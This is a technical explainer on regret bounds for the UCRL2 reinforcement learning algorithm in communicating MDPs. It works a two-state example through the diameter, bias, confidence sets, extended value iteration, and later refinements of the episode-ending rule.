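# UCRL2 regret bounds in Markov decision processes: the diameter, the reward gap and shared structure across states

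## Learning in an unknown Markov decision process, and how regret scores it

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, observes the resulting reward and new situation, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer developed the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2 at the University of Leoben. When the data are consistent with several models of the environment, UCRL2 acts on the most favourable one, an approach called optimism. Its designers cared more about the reward lost during learning than about the quality of the final behaviour. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves two upper bounds on that loss. One grows with the square root of the number of steps and holds for every environment of a given size. The other grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but its constant depends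 on how much better the best way of acting is than the next best.

### States, actions and average reward

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions available in each state. Playing action a in state s yields a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean r(s,a), and the process then moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The learner knows S and A at the outset but has to learn r and p by playing.

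An MDP with two states, x and y, is enough for most purposes. Every action gives reward 0 in x and reward 1 in y. From y, every action leads to x with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in y. In x there are two actions: the good one reaches y with probability 0.15 and the other with probability 0.1, and otherwise the learner stays in x. The good action is better only because it is more likely to reach y. Jaksch and colleagues use MDPs of this shape to prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm.

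A policy π is a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Its average reward from a starting state s is the long-run reward per step:

ρ(π,s) = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T grows without end.

There is no discounting here, so a reward at step one million counts as much as a reward at step one. In the example the average reward is simply the share of time that a policy spends in y. In the long run the process must leave x as often as it enters it. Under the good action this means 0.15 × (share of time in x) = 0.1 × (share of time in y), which gives y a share of 0.6. Under the other action both probabilities are 0.1 and the share is 0.5. The best achievable average reward, ρ*, is therefore 0.6, and the reward gap, which is the difference between ρ* and the average reward of the best policy that is not optimal, is

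g = ρ* − max{ρ(π,s) : ρ(π,s) < ρ*} = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

### Regret

Average reward is too forgiving a score for a learner. Someone who wastes the first million steps and plays perfectly ever after still has an average reward of 0.6, since a finite loss vanishes in the limit. Regret keeps the loss on the books:

regret after T steps = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

After 10,000 steps in the example, the benchmark is 6,000. A learner that always plays the wrong action in x has collected about 5,000, so its regret is about 1,000 and grows by 0.1 per step. Regret that grows in proportion to T means the learner never improves, whereas if regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero. It then remains to determine how slowly regret can grow.

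Regret compares the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path through the states, which makes it stricter than some alternatives. In work with discounted rewards, Strehl and Littman compared the learner with an optimal policy along the states that the learner happened to visit. Jaksch and colleagues object that the two notions can differ greatly. In the extreme case where future rewards count for nothing, any policy that takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret in Strehl and Littman's sense, even if it never moves to the states with good rewards. The same problem arises in the example, where both actions in x give an immediate reward of 0, so comparing only immediate rewards in x does not penalize the wrong action.

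### The one-state case: bandits

An MDP with a single state is a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines of that nickname. Nothing the learner does changes its situation, and all it has to find out is which action, or arm, pays best on average. The theory is old and fairly complete, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give a survey of it. If arm i pays Δᵢ less per pull than the best arm, the expected regret is

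Σᵢ Δᵢ × (expected number of pulls of arm i),

so the whole problem comes down to how often a good learner must pull a bad arm.

The UCB strategy (for "upper confidence bound") adds to each arm's observed average an error margin that shrinks as the pulls accumulate, and pulls the arm with the highest total. It pulls a worse arm i only if the best arm's total has dropped below its true mean, arm i's observed average has overshot its true mean by more than the margin, or arm i has had so few pulls that its margin still exceeds half of Δᵢ. The margin is chosen to make the first two events rare, and the third can persist only for about log(T)/Δᵢ² pulls of arm i. Each of these pulls adds Δᵢ to the regret, so arm i adds about log(T)/Δᵢ in total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's exact bound for rewards in [0,1] is 2α·ln(T)/Δᵢ plus a small constant, where α > 2 is a setting of the strategy. With α = 3 and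 a gap of 0.1, this is roughly 550 after 10,000 steps and 830 after a million.

An arm adds more regret when it is nearly as good as the best arm, because the two are hard to tell apart. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that this regret is unavoidable for any strategy, not only UCB, whose number of bad pulls grows more slowly than every power of T on every bandit with yes/no rewards. Under any such strategy, each worse arm adds regret that grows at least as fast as a multiple of log(T), and that multiple is also of order 1/Δᵢ when the means are well away from 0 and 1.

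The logarithmic bound grows without limit as Δᵢ approaches zero, but the regret does not, because playing an arm that is worse by Δᵢ adds at most TΔᵢ in T steps. With K arms, these two limits together allow the most regret when the gap is around √(K·log(T)/T), where they meet, and the regret there is about √(KT·log(T)). A variant of UCB by Audibert and Bubeck removes the logarithm under the root, but no strategy can do better than the order of √(KT) on all bandits. Bandits therefore have two kinds of bound, a logarithmic one for a particular instance and a square-root one for the worst instance, and UCRL2's two bounds are the counterparts for MDPs.

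### What several states add: the diameter

In a bandit a bad pull costs one bad reward, and the next pull starts afresh. In an MDP a wrong action can move the learner somewhere worse. Jaksch and colleagues describe the danger as that of ending up in a "bad part" of the MDP from which it may take up to D steps to reach a good part again. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect:

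D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of E[steps from s to s′ under π] ).

For each pair of states, the diameter uses the policy that makes the trip fastest, regardless of rewards. In the example, the trip from x to y takes 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 steps on average with the good action. The trip from y to x takes 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average whatever the learner does, so D = 10. The learner has no reason to make this longer trip, which suggests that the diameter can overstate how hard an MDP is to learn.

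An MDP with a finite diameter is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The best average reward ρ* is then the same from every starting state. Regret bounds are much less useful without this property, because an untried action might lead into a region with low rewards and no way out. A learner that tries it once loses a fixed amount on every later step, and a learner that never tries it cannot know whether it was the best action available.

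Jaksch and colleagues estimate the regret to expect in a communicating MDP by adapting the bandit rates, treating the SA state-action pairs as arms and assuming that each exploration that goes wrong loses an extra D in reward. This suggests a bound of order DSA·log(T) for a fixed gap and one of order √(DSAT) in the worst case. The worst-case rate is what a bandit with SA arms would give with only T/D pulls and a reward of D at stake in each, since D × √(SA × T/D) = √(DSAT). UCRL2's proven bounds are larger than these.

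### Bias and the Bellman gap

The diameter measures the longest trip between states, but it does not measure how much reward is at stake on the way. The bias does. The bias h*(s) is the expected total by which the rewards of optimal play exceed ρ* per step when play starts in s:

h*(s) = E[(r₁ − ρ*) + (r₂ − ρ*) + …], with s₁ = s,

where the sum runs on for ever (and, if it keeps oscillating, one takes the limit of its running averages). Only differences between states matter in what follows, and the largest such difference is the bias span, sp(h*) = max h* − min h*. The optimality equation of Richard Bellman ties bias and average reward together:

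ρ* + h*(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a)·h*(s′) }, with the sum over next states s′.

For state x and its good action, the equation becomes 0.6 + h*(x) = 0 + 0.15·h*(y) + 0.85·h*(x), so h*(y) − h*(x) = 0.6/0.15 = 4. State y gives the same answer, (1 − 0.6)/0.1 = 4. The bias span of the example is therefore 4, which means that starting in y yields four more units of reward over the whole future than starting in x. The difference also follows from the time it takes to get from x to y. The trip takes 6⅔ steps on average, and each step earns a reward of 0 instead of the average 0.6, so the total loss is 6⅔ × 0.6 = 4.

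The span never exceeds the diameter D when rewards lie between 0 and 1. From the worse of two states, the learner can reach the better one in at most D expected steps, losing at most one unit of reward per step, and then play optimally.

Because of the bias, even a player who knows everything has nonzero regret. Optimal play collects on average about 2.4 less than 0.6T when it starts in x, and about 1.6 more when it starts in y. In *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, Boone and Gaujal (2025) state the general rule that an optimal policy earns Tρ* to within the bias span. This offset does not grow with T, so it does not distort the comparison between learners.

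With the bias in hand one can price a single mistake. The Bellman gap is the expected loss from playing action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Δ*(s,a) = ρ* + h*(s) − r(s,a) − Σ p(s′|s,a)·h*(s′).

It is zero for the good action in x and 0.6 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 for the other one. The 0.2 arises because one wrong choice lowers the chance of landing in y by 0.05, and landing in y is worth 4.

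*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) shows that, as in bandits, any learner's expected regret equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it played, here the Bellman gaps, up to an error of at most sp(h*). By the definition of Δ*, the expected shortfall ρ* − r(s,a) at any step equals the Bellman gap plus the expected change in bias from this state to the next. Over all steps, the changes in bias cancel except for the bias of the first and last states, which differ by at most sp(h*).

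Applied to a fixed policy over a long time, the result connects the two kinds of gap. The average reward that a policy gives up is the sum, over states, of the share of time it spends in each state times the Bellman gap of the action it plays there. The wrong policy in the example spends half its time in x and loses 0.2 on each visit, so its reward gap g is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The difference between g, which compares whole policies, and Δ*, which compares single actions, matters because UCRL2's logarithmic bound has g in the denominator. If the wrong choice came up in a state that the policy visits once in a thousand steps, a Bellman gap of 0.2 would give a reward gap of only 0.0002.

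### From UCRL to UCRL2

Earlier learners, notably E3 (Kearns and Singh) and R-Max (Brafman and Tennenholtz), guaranteed near-optimal average reward after polynomially many steps, which translates into regret of order T^(2/3) at best. In 2006, Auer and Ortner's *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning* applied the optimism of UCB to MDPs in an algorithm named UCRL and proved that its expected regret grows only logarithmically. The proof relied on a strong assumption, that under every policy the process can get from any state to any other. The bound was also large. It grew with S⁵ and 1/g², and it contained a mixing time, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy.

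If the learner in the example had a third action in x that always stays in x, one policy would never reach y, so the assumption would fail and the mixing time would be infinite. The diameter would still be 10, because nobody has to use the new action. Auer and Ortner noticed this problem. They conjectured that a slightly modified algorithm would keep logarithmic regret in communicating MDPs, and asked whether the fastest policy could replace the slowest in the analysis.

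UCRL2 was the answer to both. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, the 2008 conference paper by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, introduced the diameter and gave both bounds with unspecified constants. The 2010 journal version, under the same title, supplies the full proofs and the constants. Later algorithms have kept the general design, and Boone and Gaujal still describe optimistic learners of this type as the state of the art for the average-reward problem.

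The square-root bound of the journal version holds for every communicating MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D. For any starting state and any T > 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)),

where δ is a confidence level that the user chooses. The logarithmic bound concerns the expected regret when δ = 1/(3T):

expected regret < 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/g + C.

Here C depends on the MDP but not on T, and it can be large. The conference paper's version of the bound had no such term.

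Both bounds have large constants. In the two-state example, a learner loses at most 0.1 per step, so its regret after T steps is at most 0.1T. With δ = 0.05, the square-root bound falls below 0.1T only after about 2.3 billion steps. The leading term of the logarithmic bound is about 9.2 million times log(T), which falls below 0.1T after around 2 billion steps. The two bounds are therefore useless for predicting regret in so small an MDP, and the useful information is in their exponents of T, D, S, A and g.

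## How UCRL2 chooses its actions

UCRL2 runs in episodes and follows one policy throughout each. At the start of an episode, it averages its observations so far and finds the MDPs close enough to these averages to be plausible. It then picks the most favourable of these MDPs and plays the best policy for it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. UCRL2 does not need to know the diameter D or the number of steps T.

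### Counts and averages

Suppose an episode starts at step t. For each pair (s,a), UCRL2 has kept the number of earlier visits N(s,a), the total reward from those visits, and the number of times each state s′ came next. Its estimates are plain averages:

r̂(s,a) = (total reward from (s,a)) / N(s,a)

p̂(s′|s,a) = (number of moves from (s,a) to s′) / N(s,a).

If a state-action pair has no visits, UCRL2 divides by 1 instead of 0 when it computes the pair's estimates. In the two-state example, a learner that has played the wrong action in x 400 times and reached y on 40 of those plays estimates that action's chance of reaching y at 0.1. The estimates stay the same until the episode ends, even though new observations come in at every step.

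### The confidence set

The averages are uncertain, and UCRL2 expresses the uncertainty as a set of MDPs. The set contains every MDP whose mean rewards r̃ (between 0 and 1) and transition probabilities p̃ satisfy two conditions for every pair (s,a):

|r̃(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ √( 7·log(2SAt/δ) / (2N(s,a)) )

Σ |p̃(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ √( 14·S·log(2At/δ) / N(s,a) ), with the sum over next states s′.

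The right-hand sides are the radii of the set, and an unvisited pair again counts as N = 1. The sum in the second condition is the 1-norm distance between two probability distributions. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one state to another gives a distribution at distance 0.2 from the original, because one entry falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1. This distance never exceeds 2, so a radius of 2 or more excludes no distributions. Each pair's radii depend only on visits to that pair, which matters a lot when states resemble each other.

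Jaksch and colleagues choose the radii so that the true MDP almost certainly lies in the set. For rewards they use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of n rewards in [0,1] differs from the true mean by ε or more by 2·exp(−2nε²). For transitions they use an inequality of Weissman and coauthors, which bounds the probability of a 1-norm error of ε or more by (2^S − 2)·exp(−nε²/2). The factor 2^S appears because the bound accounts for error on every subset of the S states. Its logarithm is proportional to S, so the transition radius has a factor of √S that the reward radius does not.

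UCRL2 sets ε so that the probability of an estimate being off by more than ε is at most δ/(60t⁷SA) for a reward and δ/(20t⁷SA) for a transition distribution. Because the number of visits to a state-action pair is random, these probabilities are summed over all possible visit counts, of which there are fewer than t, and then over all SA pairs. The set therefore misses the true MDP at step t with probability below δ/(15t⁶). At t = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, far below δ. The proof of the regret bound needs some of this margin, because a wrong set late in the run can spoil an episode as long as everything before it, but the margin also makes the sets wide.

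In the two-state example at the same step, log(2At/δ) = log(80,000) ≈ 11.3, so the transition radius is √(28 × 11.3/N) ≈ √(316/N). Every transition distribution is plausible until the radius drops below 2, after about 80 visits. If the estimated chance of reaching y is 0.1, the most distant distribution always reaches y and is at distance 1.8, so it stays in the plausible set until about 98 visits. The reward radius is √(42/N), which drops below 1 after 42 visits.

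The radii shrink slowly after that. The table is for a state-action pair that accounts for 40% of all steps and reaches y with an estimated probability of 0.1.

| Step t | Visits N | Transition radius | Highest plausible chance of reaching y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The two actions in x reach y with probabilities 0.15 and 0.1, so UCRL2 needs roughly 40,000 visits before its confidence sets are small enough to distinguish them. Later algorithms use tighter sets, based on Bernstein's inequality or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but otherwise keep the same design.

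### Extended value iteration

The confidence set contains infinitely many MDPs, so UCRL2 cannot solve them one by one. Jaksch and colleagues instead merge them into a single MDP with more actions. In the merged MDP, an action in state s consists of an ordinary action a, together with a plausible mean reward and a plausible transition distribution for a. Every policy in the merged MDP therefore specifies a plausible model and an ordinary policy, and every such pair corresponds to a policy in the merged MDP. The best policy of the merged MDP thus gives both the optimistic model and the policy to play.

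Value iteration is the standard way to solve an MDP with known rewards and transitions. It computes the highest total reward that a player can expect in one step, then in two steps, and so on, using each result to get the next. On the merged MDP it becomes extended value iteration:

u₀(s) = 0

uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of { r̂(s,a) + reward radius + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′)·uᵢ(s′) }.

The value uᵢ(s) is the highest total reward a player can expect in i steps from state s if the player may also choose the most favourable plausible model. After many iterations, each further step adds about ρ̃, the optimistic average reward, to this total in every state.

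The best plausible reward is simply the estimate plus the radius. The inner maximum over transition distributions looks harder but has an easy solution, which Jaksch and colleagues take from Strehl and Littman:

1. Sort the states by their current value uᵢ.
2. Add half the transition radius to the probability of the best state, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Remove the excess probability from the worst state, then from the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

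Suppose the learner's estimates for the wrong action in x are 0.1 for moving to y and 0.9 for staying, with a radius of 0.2. Since y is the better state, UCRL2 raises its probability to 0.2 and lowers that of x to 0.8, a total change equal to the radius of 0.2. With three states and estimates of 0.1 for the best, 0.86 for the middle and 0.04 for the worst, the best state again gets 0.2. The worst state loses all of its 0.04 and the middle one loses the remaining 0.06, which leaves 0.2, 0.8 and 0.

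In this last example, the optimistic model gives the move to the worst state probability 0, although the learner has seen it happen. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010) point out this problem in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, along with the opposite one. If the best state has never followed a certain action, its estimated probability is 0, but the optimistic model still gives it half the radius, however much evidence has accumulated against such a move. Their algorithm, KL-UCRL, avoids both problems by measuring distance with KL divergence, and they credit this for a large part of its advantage in simulations.

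The second oddity prevents UCRL2 from finding an optimal policy when the MDP has a state that no policy can reach. UCRL2 assumes the highest possible reward in that state and a small chance of getting there from every state. Jaksch and colleagues note this failure and suggest treating every transition not yet seen as impossible and adding a short exploration phase between episodes, but the resulting bounds have a large additive constant. UCRL2's own bounds give no guarantee in this case because an unreachable state makes the diameter infinite.

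One iteration takes on the order of S²A operations, because UCRL2 sorts the states only once per iteration and then computes the inner maximum in about S operations for each of the SA state-action pairs.

The iteration stops when all states gain nearly the same amount per step:

max over s of {uᵢ₊₁(s) − uᵢ(s)} − min over s of {uᵢ₊₁(s) − uᵢ(s)} < 1/√t.

The policy that attains the maxima in the last iteration then has an average reward within 1/√t of the best possible in the merged MDP. At step 1,000 this tolerance is about 0.03. Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, note that the same tolerance in KL-UCRL serves only to save computation, and that a learner with enough computing power could set it to zero.

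It is not obvious that the iteration stops, because ordinary value iteration can cycle. For example, if two states have rewards 0 and 1 and a single action that always switches between them, the total for the first state grows by 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the total for the second grows by 1, 0, 1, 0. The two gains always differ by 1, so the stopping rule never applies.

Extended value iteration avoids such cycles. The inner maximum always gives the best state some probability from every state, including the best state itself. The process can therefore stay in the best state for a step, so it is not periodic. The plausible distributions for a pair form a region with finitely many corners, and the inner maximum always lies at a corner. The merged MDP thus behaves like an MDP with finitely many actions, and the standard convergence proof applies with small changes, provided that the set of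 plausible MDPs contains at least one communicating MDP, which it does whenever it contains the true one.

Boone and Gaujal point out that the corner argument fails for KL sets because their boundary is curved. They rely instead on a theorem by Schweitzer about communicating MDPs with continuous action sets. They also replace each update with the average of the old and new values, which rules out cycles as well. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) uses a similar mixture with a weight of 0.9 on the new values.

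### When an episode ends

UCRL2 counts the visits v(s,a) within the current episode separately from the N(s,a) visits before it. The episode ends when the learner arrives in a state where the policy's action a satisfies

v(s,a) = max{1, N(s,a)}.

By the end of an episode, some state-action pair has doubled its total visit count or been visited for the first time. No previously visited pair can more than double its count within an episode, so an episode is at most about as long as all earlier episodes together.

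The rule keeps the number of episodes small. A pair with N visits in total can have doubled at most log₂(N) times. For a fixed number of steps T, the number of doublings over all pairs is largest when every pair has the same number of visits, T/(SA), and it is then SA·log₂(T/SA). First visits and rounding add at most 2SA + 1 episodes, so for T ≥ SA the number m of episodes satisfies

m ≤ SA·log₂(8T/(SA)).

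In the two-state example, with four state-action pairs, this allows at most 83 episodes in a million steps. Having few episodes means running extended value iteration only a few times. It also helps to limit the regret. When the policy changes, the learner may be in a state that is bad for the new one, and the regret proof allows a loss of up to D for each change. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, use the same limit on the number of episodes for an algorithm that has a smaller regret bound than UCRL2 and still ends its episodes by doubling.

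### Why optimism leads to exploration

UCRL2 explores only because it is optimistic. If the true MDP is in the confidence set, the optimistic average reward ρ̃ is at least ρ* − 1/√t, since the true MDP with its optimal policy is one of the options. If the chosen policy really earns about ρ̃ per step, the learner loses almost nothing compared with an optimal policy. If it earns less, the optimistic model must be wrong about some state-action pair that the policy visits, because pairs it never visits don't affect its average reward. Each visit to that pair shrinks its confidence radius, so the error cannot last. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the same intuition, that optimism either causes no regret or leads to quick learning.

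A learner that chose actions using only its averages would lack this protection. If the first few plays of the good action in x happened not to reach y, the learner would underestimate that action and switch to the other one, and it might never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

To see how UCRL2 behaves in one episode, suppose that the episode starts at step 132,000 in the two-state example, with δ = 0.05. In state x, the learner has played the good action 45,300 times and the wrong one 9,400 times. It has visited state y 77,300 times and played both actions there equally often. All its estimates happen to be exact.

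| In state x | Good action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Visits so far | 45,300 | 9,400 |
| Transition radius | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| True chance of reaching y | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Optimistic chance of reaching y | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Optimistic reward in x | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Optimistic average reward | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| True average reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The optimistic averages are so high partly because the model also lowers the chance of leaving y from 0.1 to about 0.046. Extended value iteration takes about 20 iterations to find these averages. The wrong action's average is slightly higher only because the learner has less data on that action, and UCRL2 plays it in x for the whole episode.

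The episode ends when the count of the wrong action has doubled to 18,800. The policy spends half its time in x, so these 9,400 additional plays take about 18,800 steps. At a loss of 0.1 per step, they add roughly 1,900 to the regret. By the end of the episode, the radius of the wrong action has fallen to 0.16 and its optimistic average reward to 0.81. The good action's optimistic average reward is still 0.82, so UCRL2 returns to it.

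While the learner plays the good action, that action's confidence radius shrinks, and the radius of the wrong action grows slightly because its formula contains log(t). Eventually the wrong action looks better again and the learner returns to it. No sensible learner can avoid these returns altogether, just as none can avoid the worse arms of a bandit, but their length depends on the rule that ends the episodes.

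### Late stretches of suboptimal play

In the example episode, after about 4,000 more plays of the wrong action, its optimistic average reward had fallen below that of the good action. But UCRL2 computes a new policy only when a count has doubled, so it played the wrong action another 5,400 times. These extra plays caused more than half of the episode's regret.

Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes*, introduced a measure for this problem, the regret of exploration, which Boone and Gaujal later extended to all communicating MDPs. Roughly, an exploration time is a step at which the learner drops a policy that is optimal from its current state for one that may use a suboptimal action. The regret of exploration is the expected regret in the T steps after such a moment, for exploration times late in the run:

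RegExp(T) = lim sup over exploration times t of E[regret between t and t + T].

Here the regret in a window is the sum of the Bellman gaps of the actions played in it. It measures how bad a single return to suboptimal actions can be after the learner has had plenty of time to learn.

The 2025 paper proves that the doubling rule makes the regret of exploration grow in proportion to T, which is the worst possible rate. By step t, a learner with logarithmic regret has played a suboptimal action on the order of log(t) times, so doubling that count takes about log(t) more plays, a number that grows without limit. For any window length, bad episodes late enough in the run therefore last longer than the window, and the learner plays badly throughout it. The theorem covers MDPs in which every policy keeps returning to all states and in which the learner never stops exploring. It applies to UCRL2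 and, up to mild adjustments, to most of its successors, since they end episodes by doubling or a similar rule. Their total regret can still be logarithmic, because bad episodes become rarer as they become longer.

The remedy in the earlier of the two papers is the performance test, which ends an episode when the optimistic average reward of the current policy has fallen clearly below the best optimistic average reward. This makes the regret of exploration logarithmic, but the proof covers only MDPs with deterministic transitions, and the learner has to run extended value iteration at almost every step.

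The 2025 paper replaces the test by a simple change in the counting rule, the vanishing multiplicative rule. An episode that started at step t ends when a pair's total count exceeds

(1 + f(t)) · max{1, N(s,a)},

where f is a function that falls towards zero. With f = 1 at all times this is essentially the doubling rule. In the experiments f(t) = √(log(t)/t), which is about 0.0095 at step 132,000. In the example, the episode with the wrong action would then end after 89 plays of it instead of 9,400. UCRL2 might choose the same policy again, but it would do so on fresh data, and it would switch soon after the good action had become the more promising one.

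Boone and Gaujal prove three results for KL-UCRL with this rule:

- If f does not shrink faster than 1/√t, the worst-case regret is still of order DS√(AT·log(T)), the order they state for the doubling rule.
- For any positive f, the regret on a fixed MDP is at most of order log(T)·log(log(T)), which is slightly worse than logarithmic.
- If f shrinks faster than 1/log(t), the regret of exploration is of order log(T) instead of T.

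The last condition ensures that, late in the run, a suboptimal pair gets at most one visit per episode. The pair's count is of order log(t), so f(t) times the count eventually drops below 1.

The results for a fixed MDP and for the regret of exploration need further assumptions. Rewards must be 0 or 1 and truly random. Unless the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible, every action must also have a positive chance of leading to every state. The MDP must also be non-degenerate, as almost all MDPs are, meaning that a small change in the rewards does not change which actions have a Bellman gap of zero. The worst-case result needs none of these conditions, but its dependence on A looks optimistic. With f(t) = √(log(t)/t), the paper's bound on the number of episodes is of order SA√(T·log(T)). At a loss of up to D per episode, the total exceeds the stated regret bound by a factor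 of √A.

Short episodes suffice because the confidence sets of rarely and often visited pairs behave differently. The highest plausible mean reward of a pair with n visits is its average reward plus a margin of about √(log(t)/n). Another k visits change the average by random noise of about √k/n and reduce the margin by about k·√(log(t))/(2n√n). For a suboptimal pair, n is of order log(t), so the reduction is of order k/n. After a moderate number of visits this outweighs the noise, and the highest plausible mean reward reliably falls. For an optimal pair, n is of order t, so the reduction is negligible and the highest plausible mean reward only fluctuates. Boone and Gaujal call this the shrinking–shaking effect. A learner that plays a suboptimal policy therefore soon has the evidence to abandon it, but it must recompute its policy often enough to use that evidence.

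They tested the rule on a three-state version of RiverSwim, a standard environment that is hard to learn. They ran UCRL2, its Bernstein version UCRL2B and KL-UCRL for a million steps each, once with the doubling rule and once with the new rule. The regret of exploration is a limit, which no experiment can observe, so they measured the largest regret over the next T steps among all exploration times after step 100,000. This regret grew linearly in T for all three algorithms under the doubling rule and more slowly than T under the new rule.

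On a randomly chosen MDP with five states and two actions, the new rule also lowered the regret averaged over 256 runs. In single runs, periods of suboptimal play became much shorter, though some long ones remained with KL-UCRL. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the expected loss after a relapse and not every individual loss. The environments are small, so the experiments do not show how large the benefit is with many states.

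The vanishing multiplicative rule requires more computation than doubling but less than the performance test. In the two-state example, using f(t) = √(log(t)/t) raises the limit on the number of episodes in a million steps from 83 to about 14,000. The performance test would need up to a million runs of extended value iteration. In their talk slides, *The Sliding Regret*, Boone and Gaujal (2024) compared the two remedies on a ten-state RiverSwim. The regret curves looked similar, and the version with the vanishing multiplicative rule ran ten times faster.

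## Where each factor of the square-root regret bound comes from

Under UCRL2's square-root bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret after T steps ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)) for every T > 1.

The proof by Jaksch and colleagues bounds the regret by the gap between the reward the optimistic model predicts and the reward the learner gets. This gap comes only from chance or from errors in the model, and the confidence radii limit the model errors. The diameter enters because an error in a transition probability matters more when the possible next states have very different values.

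### Bad luck with rewards and confidence sets

Let vₖ(s,a) be the number of visits to a pair during episode k, Nₖ(s,a) the number before it, and tₖ the step at which the episode starts. If every visit paid exactly its mean reward, the regret would be the sum over episodes of

Δₖ = Σ vₖ(s,a)·(ρ* − r(s,a)), with the sum over all pairs.

Actual rewards fluctuate around their means. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their total falls short of the sum of the means by more than √((5/8)·T·log(8T/δ)) is below δ/(12T^(5/4)). With δ = 0.05, this allowance is about 300 after 10,000 steps. The two-state example doesn't need it, because each state's reward is fixed at 0 or 1.

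Jaksch and colleagues treat the rewards as independent given the visit counts. This is not strictly true, because the learner uses earlier rewards to decide where to go, so the counts depend on those rewards. Fruit and colleagues instead use a martingale argument, which requires only that each reward has the right mean given everything that happened before it. This yields a term of the same order, 2√(T·log(4T/δ)).

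The other kind of bad luck is a confidence set that misses the true MDP. The later steps of the proof fail in an episode that starts with such a set, so Jaksch and colleagues count one unit of regret for each step of that episode. Under the doubling rule, an episode that starts at step t lasts at most t steps, so it adds at most t to the regret. They then divide the run at step T^(1/4), which is about step 32 in a run of a million. Even if every earlier set were wrong, the regret from those episodes would be at most 1 + 2 + … + T^(1/4), which is at most √T. The failure probability at step t is below δ/(15t⁶), so the probability that any later set is wrong is below δ/(12T^(5/4)).

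### Replacing the benchmark by the prediction

Suppose now that the set at the start of episode k contains the true MDP. The policy that UCRL2 chooses has an average reward ρ̃ₖ in the optimistic model, and ρ̃ₖ is at least ρ* − 1/√tₖ. Therefore

Δₖ ≤ Σ vₖ(s,a)·(ρ̃ₖ − r(s,a)) + Σ vₖ(s,a)/√tₖ.

The unknown ρ* no longer appears. The first sum compares the policy's predicted average reward with its true mean rewards, so it measures how much the model overestimates the policy's reward.

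This step of the proof already makes the bound loose, because it bounds the sum of all overestimates, including the many that cause no loss. In the example episode that started at step 132,000, UCRL2 played the wrong action in x, with a predicted average reward of 0.83 and a true average of 0.50. The real loss was 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per step, while the overestimate was 0.33 per step. If UCRL2 had played the good action, it would have lost nothing, but the overestimate would still have been 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22 per step.

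### Values differ by at most D

The central lemma of the proof concerns uᵢ(s), the total that extended value iteration computes for i steps from s. If the confidence set contains the true MDP, then for every i

max over s of uᵢ(s) − min over s of uᵢ(s) ≤ D.

The proof adapts the argument that bounds the bias span by D. With i steps available, a player in state s′ can take the fastest route to a better state s″ and then follow the best plan for s″ until the steps run out. The player misses only the last steps of that plan. On average there are at most D of these, each worth at most 1, so the best total from s′ is at least uᵢ(s″) − D.

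The trip is possible because extended value iteration searches a merged MDP that contains the true actions along with all the plausible ones. The fastest route in the true MDP is therefore always available, so the merged MDP's diameter is at most D, even though a single plausible MDP might have a much larger one. The true D thus limits the values in the optimistic model, and UCRL2 does not need to know D. Boone and Gaujal restate the lemma for the bias of the optimistic policy and call it crucial for analysing algorithms that use extended value iteration.

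The argument assumes that the traveller earns nothing on the way. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, keep the rewards of the trip in the calculation, so that a step with reward r costs only 1 − r. In place of the diameter they get

κ = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of E[sum of (1 − reward) on the way from s to s′] ),

which is never larger than D when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They prove that κ can replace D in the bound (or 1 can, if κ is smaller than 1), without any change to the algorithm. Their objection to the diameter is that it ignores rewards altogether. Two MDPs with the same transitions get the same bound even if one of them pays the maximum reward at every step, so that nobody could lose anything there.

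In the two-state example, the 6⅔ steps from x to y each have reward 0 and cost 6⅔ in total, while the 10 steps from y to x each have reward 1 and cost 0, so κ = 6⅔ while D = 10. The values differ by even less. In the episode that started at step 132,000, the optimistic value of y exceeded that of x by about 3.6.

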